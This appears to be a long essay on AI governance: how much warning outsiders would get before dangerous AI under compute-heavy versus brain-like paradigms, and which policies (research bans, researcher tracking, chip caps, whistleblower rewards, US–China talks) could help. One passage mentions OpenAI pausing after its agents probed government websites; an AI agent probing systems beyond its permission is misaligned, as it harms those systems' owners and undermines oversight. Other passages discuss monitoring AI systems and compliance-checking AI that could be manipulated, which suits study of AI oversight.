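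An observer who sees a site being built may still misjudge whose models it will serve, because plans for its use can change. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* describes an original plan for Oracle to lease the site and then lease it on to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. Stargate replaced that plan. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) explains that OpenAI later intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but changed its mind, and Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

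### A larger run, with unknown abilities

Observers could predict the size of the training runs that the Abilene site would make possible. Crusoe disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates that four buildings provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, so the two that were probably in full operation by September 2025 provide about 250,000. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent, those two buildings could perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.7 times the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. The complete site could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time.

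OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its first run on more than 100,000 chips and began releasing it in September 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* adds that the company already planned to bring 400,000 online, so outsiders know that a run on several times as many chips may follow. They can also look further ahead. If OpenAI and its partners keep to their plans, the seven Stargate sites should together provide the equivalent of 20 million H100s by 2029, as much AI compute as the world had at the end of 2025.

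Governments cannot tell from any of this what the resulting models will be able to do. Even an unusually large training run may not produce a clearly better model, as happened with Grok 4. Governments could see from the construction at Abilene that OpenAI would be able to train larger models, which is a good reason to have evaluators ready. But they could not tell from it whether the evaluators should look first at hacking, biology or mathematics.

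### Two years or less for a brain-like system

For brain-like AGI, the first sign that most people would recognise comes much later. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research, over zero to two calendar years, between the new paradigm's first impressive result and superintelligence. The upper figures would fit a group of fifteen people working for two years. At the low end, a single training run crosses the gap within a week. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence and the same gap takes millions of person-years to cross.

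Byrnes thinks the new paradigm will be hard to develop, but he expects nearly all the difficulty to come before most people notice it. Language models have made it harder for a new method to get noticed, because it will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't. Until then, he expects the field to look like probabilistic programming does now, with enthusiasts and a few commercial uses but little wider interest.

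A brain-like system would also not get a head start from copying human text. It would have to learn language and do useful intellectual work largely on its own before it impressed anyone. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would already have stopped it at this earlier stage.

After that, he sees many easy ways to improve the system, such as enlarging it, running it faster, making it more curious, or copying it and combining what the copies learn. Progress would be slow only if some obstacle allowed impressive results but still prevented superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. Developers who got stuck could look for missing details in about 100,000 papers on the brain.

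He also thinks the developers would probably not release the system first. A team that needs few chips does not need early revenue to pay for them, and its engineers would achieve more by improving the model than by turning the current version into a product. Concerns about safety or the system's welfare might delay release further. Without a release, outsiders would have nothing to test. Even testers with access might underestimate a system that keeps learning, because it can fail a test and work out the answer later.

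### What early, inefficient versions would reveal

Greenblatt expects brain-like AI to work badly before it works well, as technologies usually do. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he describes the kind of obstacle that Byrnes can't think of. To match top experts, early systems might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, although they would already be better than people at some tasks. Developers would then have to make the method more efficient.

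Published rates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of how long this would take. A 1,000-fold improvement takes 6.3 years at threefold a year, 3 years at tenfold and 1.7 years at sixtyfold. If the system needs that much improvement before it can run on modest hardware, Byrnes's two-year limit requires progress of more than thirtyfold a year. He would reply that rates measured on language models don't apply. That may be true, but then no measured rate supports his estimate.

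Greenblatt also suggests mixing in imitation, which might mean using 10²⁶ FLOP to train an early system on the best human data. Customers and rival companies would notice that system. Byrnes replies that the mixture would be no better than a language model and probably worse, so it would not count as the first impressive result.

The history of Go programs is the closest thing to a precedent, and it supports Greenblatt's view. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replies that if the comparison held, language models would automate a substantial part of human work before the new paradigm arrived, and the new paradigm would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best humans. Byrnes had already called the comparison imperfect, but a better one would need a method that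 went from obscure to superhuman without an intermediate stage, and he offers no example from AI.

If Greenblatt is right, outsiders would have more than a year of warning, while someone ran an impressive but expensive version of the method. If Byrnes is right, their only warning would be obscure papers. Byrnes thinks the paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, which may leave a long time to prepare, but a government could not tell how much time was left.

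### Why a late insight would be more abrupt

Byrnes's forecast resembles an older argument about hardware and software. Several prominent researchers had predicted that once computing power comparable to a brain's became cheap, the software for human-level AI would follow within about two decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if the software were harder to develop than the hardware.

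Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two cases. In the first, hardware is the limit. Researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford enough computing power, so the first system uses nearly all the hardware they have. They can't run many more copies until they get more chips, and further progress is roughly as fast and predictable as hardware growth.

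In the second case, researchers have enough hardware but lack an idea. Computers keep improving while they search for it, so when they find it they can immediately run many copies, or one very fast copy. Sandberg calls the surplus a "hardware overhang". If chips reached the necessary level *y* years before the software and computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, the price of running one copy at the start pays for this many at the end:

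copies = 2^(y/d)

With a doubling time of two years, a ten-year delay gives 32 copies and a twenty-year delay gives 1,024. Sandberg concludes that if AI arrives late, it will probably arrive suddenly, and that it is hard to make a coherent case for a late but gradual arrival.

For a brain-like method, a large overhang may already exist. At Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's compute, the completed Abilene site could run the equivalent of about 400,000 people. Byrnes's much lower estimate implies that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could run the equivalent of about 400 million. Experiments are also getting cheaper. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimated that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, one figure for a human lifetime of learning, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030.

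Sandberg thought software was probably the limit. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that research depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 working for ten. He wrote this two years before AlexNet, and developers have since obtained large and fairly regular gains by adding hardware. This makes language models look much more like his first case, in which hardware is the limit.

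Even so, their arrival might not be gradual. Training a modern model takes far more hardware than running it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten, it can run 10,000 copies on the same machines as soon as training ends. Sandberg assumed in his first case that developers would have little computing power to spare, which isn't true for language models. His argument about predictability holds up better, because outsiders can see the 100,000 chips beforehand.

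### Signs that do not produce agreement

People can see the same sign and still disagree about whether to act. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when two actors sat with them and pretended not to care.

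Yudkowsky thinks the students worried less about wasting effort than about looking foolish. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He argues that there will be many signs that AGI is coming but nothing that works like a fire alarm, because people will always have a respectable way to explain each sign away.

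An achievement may show only that a task was easier than people thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about how well narrow methods could play chess than about general intelligence. Yudkowsky considered AlphaGo's success at Go a more important sign because its methods were more general, but he knew of no way to tell from it how many years away AGI was.

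Another reason is that even the best-informed people can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright reportedly thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. People outside the leading projects knew even less.

Yudkowsky's cases show that a distinguished researcher's inability to see how to build something is poor evidence that nobody will build it within three years. They don't show that AGI is near, because he picked them for their failed forecasts and acknowledges that other people said "fifty years" when it really was fifty.

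Survey evidence suggests that experts' forecasts of AGI are fragile. Researchers asked one group of machine-learning specialists when machines could fully automate all occupations, and the group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Another group, asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay offered an explanation less embarrassing to the experts than his. The first group had just forecast when several particular occupations would be automated, and may have put "all occupations" much later to be consistent.

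Another commenter found a weakness in the essay's strongest claim, that there will never be an alarm. People respond to fire alarms largely because schools drill them to. If governments and companies agreed in advance which result would trigger which response, they could perhaps act without first agreeing about AGI. OpenAI's pause after its agents probed government websites shows that a specific incident can move a company to act while the larger question about AGI remains open. But a drill works only for signs that people have thought of, and a brain-like system might not produce any of those.

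### When the company already has the chips

Outsiders had warning at Abilene because the company still had to obtain buildings and machines. A company that already has them can adopt a new method without applying for a permit or telling its investors. Whether the idea comes from its own researchers or from a paper by someone with no large computers, there is no new capital spending for outsiders to notice.

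This remains true even if Greenblatt is right that early versions would be inefficient. If a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the middle figure used earlier, and the first brain-like system needs 1,000 times more, the complete Abilene site could perform the required 10²⁷ FLOP in about 29 days. A small team would have to look for a data centre to run this early version, and the search would reveal the team, but OpenAI could run it as one more job in a data centre it already uses.

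The remaining signs are mostly inside the company. Managers move chips and staff between projects, and a few researchers see test results that don't fit the usual trend. An embedded evaluator or an employee might disclose this, but satellite images would show the same cooling fans running as the month before. If the company used the model only internally, the first public sign could come well after the capability arrived.

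A surprise breakthrough is more likely to come from an insight inside a large company than from someone with a gaming card in a basement. The company scenario does not require the finished system to run on little compute, and it fits Alexander's expectation that developers would scale up any successful method on the chips they had. It is also easier to govern, because officials know which companies to ask. Officials can use data-centre maps to see where a breakthrough could be put to use quickly, but they need access to the companies' research to learn that one has happened.

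AI systems that do research could shorten the warning further. Forethought describes improvements to a model's design, training methods, data and surrounding software. These would make the model more capable on existing hardware, so the pace of progress would not depend on how fast factories can make chips. Automated researchers might also find the new paradigm that Byrnes expects humans to find, although he thinks language models will never be more than useful research tools.

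More researchers would not speed up discovery in proportion. They may run short of compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a second possible shortage, of methods for dividing work among many researchers and combining the results. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities:

effective effort = min(research inputs, inputs that the available methods can coordinate)

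If a company can run a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only 10,000 of them, the other 990,000 add nothing. In the past, coordination methods usually improved fast enough to keep up with the number of researchers. Automation could increase that number much more quickly, and outsiders would then have some extra time while coordination caught up. How much is unclear, because AI systems might also get better at coordinating themselves.

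A company could give these systems a lot of computing power without buying more. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference, so moving all of it to research would have doubled the research share. Customers would have noticed losing the service, but they would have been much less likely to notice a shift of a tenth of the inference compute, or to interpret it correctly.

### Five paradigms compared

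The table compares five ways of building AI using the same questions. Entries marked "inferred" are judgements based on how the paradigm works, because nobody has measured them.

| Paradigm | Main input | Visible signs | Capable actors | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled language models | Compute | Spending, permits, buildings and chip deliveries | A handful of large companies | One to two years before a much larger run, with little indication of its abilities |
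| Agents trained in simulation | Compute and realistic simulated worlds (inferred) | Data centres, if training is expensive; results in games and robotics (inferred) | From a few companies to thousands of groups, depending on cost (inferred) | Months to years (inferred) |
| Hand-built symbolic systems | Skilled staff who write rules | Long-term hiring and partly working products (inferred) | Hundreds of organisations with money and patience (inferred) | Several years (inferred) |
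| Brain emulation | Brain scans, neuroscience and compute | Scanning facilities and emulations of small animals (inferred) | Very few before the first success, many more if the files leak (inferred) | Years before the first emulation, perhaps very little afterwards (inferred) |
| Brain-like AGI | An idea | Papers and code that seem unimportant | Tens of thousands once the method is known, according to Byrnes | Zero to two years according to Byrnes; longer if Greenblatt is right |

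The row for simulation-trained agents is the least certain. AlphaZero could practise in a simulated board game, which takes little compute to run. An agent that had to learn business or biology the same way would need a far richer simulated world. If building and running that world took a data centre, the warning would be similar to that for language models.

The symbolic row draws on Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 350 person-years. Several dozen people worked on it for decades, but it never reached general intelligence. Because people had to enter the knowledge piece by piece, outsiders had plenty of time to follow its progress. Lenat's estimate is also a reason to be cautious about Byrnes's estimate of thirty person-years, since both men were guessing how much work remained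 on a kind of system nobody had built.

Brain emulation would probably give early warning because researchers have to work up from small brains. In 2024 an international team published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, so scanning one would take an industrial operation that outsiders could hardly miss. But as Hanson argued, an emulation is of little use until it is finished. Sandberg notes that the hardware overhang applies here too. If the scanning were complete and only a problem in neuroscience remained, solving it could turn a long, visible project into many working copies within days.

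## Policies for a paradigm whose compute needs are unknown

Governments have to choose policies before anyone knows which of these paradigms will produce a dangerous system first. If that system needs a data centre, officials can start by regulating the chips, but otherwise they can target only ideas, people and ordinary computers. Barnett and Scher (2025) list about 400 open questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and say that hardly anyone has studied how governments could restrain AI by means other than controlling compute.

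### Restricting research and publication

A government could forbid certain research, or allow it but forbid publication. Barnett and Scher think some precedents in American law are worth studying. The Invention Secrecy Act lets officials keep a patent application secret. The "born secret" doctrine treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government.

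In 1979 the government used that doctrine against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article. Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case. The courts never settled whether such censorship is constitutional, but the case shows that a ban achieves little once several people can work out the secret independently.

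Scher and colleagues want the research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty to be as narrow as possible, so that people can still build specialised AI for safe purposes. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes 28 ways to check compliance. At known companies, researchers could register plans for sensitive work and submit papers for review before publication. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Scher warns that inspectors would need proof that the system had been given the right code and that nobody had manipulated it. Inspectors could also work inside the company permanently, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff have done at every American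 nuclear power plant since 1978.

He deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban, which is the hardest question for an unknown paradigm. A narrow ban would cover work that already improves leading systems but miss a toy model of the cortex whose importance nobody recognises. A ban broad enough to include the toy model would also stop much ordinary neuroscience, some of it useful for treating brain disease. Officials who singled out one line of research would also face Szilard's dilemma.

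Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, a discovery ten years away would then take 100 to 1,000 years. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, because researchers often duplicate one another's work, it would take about 32 to 100 years. Even the shorter delays would be very valuable, but they apply only to research that the ban covers. Computers would also keep improving unless the treaty limited them, so the hardware overhang would be larger when somebody made the discovery.

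### Tracking and interviewing researchers

Advocates of controls on people point out that few people can advance the frontier. Scher reports estimates ranging from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies. He considers tens of thousands reasonable. Barnett suggests that governments track these researchers and interview them regularly about their work. He adds that a state would struggle to recruit many of the best researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

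The number of interviewers needed depends on how many people officials count as researchers. If two interviewers spent a day on each researcher once a year, covering 30,000 researchers would take 60,000 working days, or about 270 full-time interviewers. Covering 30 million would take about 270,000 interviewers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for interviews, since it lets inspectors question staff at a site. Scher also considers surveillance of finances and communications, monitoring software on work computers, and sting operations in which agents offer researchers illegal jobs. He includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they work for screening. These methods would burden thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and some of them would probably move to a country that refused to take part.

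Governments could also offer researchers better alternatives. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid former weapons scientists to do civilian work, and Barnett and Scher suggest learning from that case. They also ask whether easier immigration could attract AI experts to countries that join a treaty. Such offers restrict liberty far less than surveillance does, but a researcher who expects to make a historic discovery may turn them down.

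These policies work best for the paradigm that officials already know. A register of frontier researchers would mostly contain people who build language models, and might well omit the neuroscientist or graduate student who found a replacement for them. Scher's list of likely violators includes academics with few resources, whom he expects to make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all.

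Barnett thinks controls on human researchers would become far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier company's chips could eventually do the work of millions of top researchers. Interviews with 30,000 people would then cover only a small part of the research. Scher thinks automation would help inspectors in one respect, because monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But inspectors would need to know where the systems are running, and a small model on somebody's own computer would be much harder to find than a human research team.

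### Limits on ordinary chips

In his study of past innovations, Barnett describes two ways to limit small-scale computing. A hardware cap restricts the total speed of the chips someone may own. His example cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five H100s, or about 24 RTX 5090 gaming cards. A FLOP cap restricts how many operations someone may perform in a given period. His example is 10²¹ a month, which two of those gaming cards would exceed if they ran at peak speed all month.

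Neither limit would stop the project Byrnes imagines. One gaming card is well below the hardware cap. Under the FLOP cap, the decisive training run would take 20 months at his higher estimate of 2 × 10²² FLOP, and five months at his lower estimate of about 5 × 10²¹. That delay would be useful, but only if the team obeyed the cap. To enforce it, a government would need reliable counters in consumer hardware and some way to deal with the cards people already own.

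The United States has already restricted exports of a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, under its October 2023 rules. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China. But controlling sales to another country is much easier than supervising how millions of people at home use their computers, and even MIRI's researchers do not propose such supervision.

Barnett recommends the milder measure of limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from cloud companies. The chips would then stay in a few large data centres. Universities and start-ups would keep their access to computing power but would depend on companies that could raise prices, monitor their work or refuse them service. The measure could prevent small clusters of H100s from spreading, but it would do nothing about gaming cards.

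### Safety research before the paradigm matures

Byrnes puts more hope in technical work done in advance. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that researchers can already study the likely design of a brain-like AI, because they can study brains. They could try to work out how the brain produces motives such as concern for other people, and how developers might give a machine similar ones. They could also prepare procedures for testing such a system in isolation.

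He thinks this has to happen before the paradigm looks important, because the new systems would offer little help in time. He expects that by the time a brain-like AI could contribute to safety research, it could very easily invent superintelligence. That would take only a little more trial and error, whereas the safety work would need difficult new concepts.

Such research doesn't restrict anyone's liberty and is cheap compared with a data centre. Its main danger is that a better understanding of how the brain learns could help someone build the AI sooner. In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt acknowledged that Byrnes might be withholding some of his arguments for a similar reason.

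The research might also focus on the wrong kind of system. Greenblatt gives brain-like AI less than a 50% chance even if AGI turns out to be very different from language models. Testing procedures would probably be useful for several paradigms, but a theory of brain-like motives might not be. Even a correct theory would protect people only if developers used it. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of possible developers, so a safe design would have to be about as easy to use as an unsafe one.

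### Whether limits push research toward cheaper methods

Byrnes complains that public campaigns against AI focus on language models and so help the researchers who want to replace language models. Those researchers can tell campaigners that they dislike language models too. He says almost everyone he can think of who does this work already presents it as close to safety work, using words such as "controllability", "robustness" and even "interpretability". He considers these researchers sincere but mistaken.

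Campaigners could reply that they warned about AI in general terms for decades, and hardly anyone listened until the public could see language models. Byrnes anticipates this reply in a footnote and admits he has no good answer. He shows that researchers could exploit the campaigns, but not that money or talent has moved as a result. Still, looking for a safer paradigm does appeal to some people who want a halt, including Barnett and Scher, who list it among the options humanity might consider during a long moratorium.

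Limits on compute could have a similar effect. In his study of innovations, Barnett says strong caps could plausibly shift research toward methods that take less compute to develop and are more useful for systems trained with less compute. Governments would then have slowed the AI they can monitor by tracking compute, and pushed research toward AI that this tracking misses. Barnett and Scher raise, as a research question, whether export controls could unintentionally speed up algorithmic progress.

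People usually cite DeepSeek as evidence that this has already happened. The Chinese company trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips to comply with American export rules. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, which was a fairly direct response to the restriction.

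The same report gives enough information to estimate how much compute the training run used. For each token, a model like this needs about six operations per active parameter. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest Llama 3 model, more than eleven times as much as for V3. V3, released five months later, still did better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's comparison. At the threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, five months of ordinary progress would account for only a 1.6-fold improvement in efficiency.

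The export controls may explain part of the difference, but Meta's design explains some of it too. Meta's model uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 uses only a small share of its own. Google, which has no shortage of chips, has also built models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for V3 and found that DeepSeek itself had developed 5 of them, a number he thinks is probably inflated because developers tend to cite their own work. Nobody can observe how efficient DeepSeek would have become with unlimited access to chips.

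Chinese developers describe their shortage of compute as a serious handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute and said it planned to use more. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to new research. DeepSeek's reported plan for a one-gigawatt data centre also suggests that the company does not regard efficiency as a substitute for chips.

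American supporters of the controls agree. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important, and told ChinaTalk that the company's ability to stay near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most significant factor within US control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient in frontier AI. These statements all come from Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, so they are weaker evidence than what the Chinese developers say about themselves.

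The controls therefore probably encouraged some efficiency within the same paradigm. DeepSeek improved the transformer and then looked for more chips to run it on. Its gains are still a problem for training thresholds, because it published its methods for anyone to use, but they aren't evidence that chip shortages drive companies to look for a brain-like algorithm. A strict treaty would be different, because export controls leave Chinese companies able to keep improving language models, whereas MIRI's limits would largely prevent it. Researchers who wanted to continue would have a much stronger reason to try other approaches.

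### Measures with some value under either paradigm

Some measures would be worth having whether AI needs a data centre or only an idea, though none works equally well in both cases.

| Measure | If AI needs a data centre | If an idea is enough | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI chips | Officials know who could carry out a large training run | Officials know who could scale up the idea quickly, but not who has it | Less commercial privacy |
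| Reporting capabilities | Officials learn what unreleased models can do | Useful only if small developers have to report too | Paperwork and the risk of leaks |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Hundreds of insiders could come forward | Perhaps five insiders could, and they may be friends | Some false accusations |
| Defences against misuse | Less harm from stolen or copied models | Less harm from weaker systems, whoever built them | Public spending |

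Chip tracking varies the most in value. It would be essential to a treaty on large training runs and nearly useless against a team with one gaming card. It would have considerable value in the case Greenblatt expects, where the first version of a new method needs a large cluster. Barnett wants new AI chips to work only if they securely confirm their location, so that an owner could not simply turn the feature off. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that location checks and outside safety audits would together add perhaps 1% to costs. The writer says he doesn't know the exact details, so his guess only suggests that the cost may be small.

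Barnett's reporting proposal covers capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. The FLOP thresholds in California and New York would exempt systems built under a low-compute paradigm, so the law would have to base the duty to report on what a system can do. Such a duty is hard to define because existing benchmarks often miss important capabilities and researchers can't easily convert a score into a level of risk. A vague duty would also burden thousands of harmless start-ups. A narrower rule might require a report only when a system does something on a short official list, such as carrying out a research project without human help.

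Scher models his proposal for whistleblowers on the American financial regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the money it collects from offenders and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families. The payment rule would work better for large companies than for small teams. Five people with a rented computer could pay only a small fine, so an informant's share of it would be worth little compared with a share in their invention, which might be worth billions. Rewards for exposing a small team would therefore have to come from public funds.

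Defences against misuse depend least on the paradigm. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences without knowing what kind of AI helped the customer, and patched software is safer against any attacker. Barnett and Scher are still pessimistic about relying on defence, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to stop. Byrnes doubts that any such preparation would contain a superintelligence. The defences would be more useful against people using weaker AI, which is reason enough to build them.

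### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counts 1,224 signatories and strongly supports the request, though he would go somewhat further.

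The request does not mention chips, but it best fits a compute-heavy paradigm because it concerns automated research at the frontier, and a company needs a lot of computing power to run thousands of automated researchers. Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei's September essay proposed coordination among companies and cooperation among governments. These steps could control the pace only if the important developers are few and known, which is likely as long as leadership depends on compute.

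Governments can already put pressure on such developers without counting their chips. Fortune reports that export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials could not have done this to a team they didn't know about. A pacing agreement would give an unknown team more time to get ahead, as a treaty would, so it would make watching for new paradigms more important.

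### The US–China dialogue

International pacing would depend above all on the United States and China. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks that the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the first meeting by November. The two governments would also set up a channel to warn each other about incidents.

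War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. It compares the talks to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary arrangements that rivals used to try to avoid misunderstandings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a similarly limited agenda before the next summit. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he wanted the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and establish the incident channel.

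Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States had tightened its technology restrictions only days before. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had announced any agreement on verification by late November.

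Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that could control or restrain superintelligence, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A treaty with inspections is therefore unlikely while he holds that position. Barnett suggests the smaller step of having the two countries tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Knowing where the data centres are would matter mainly if AI remains compute-heavy. The incident channel could help under any paradigm, but only if the government concerned had itself learned of the incident.
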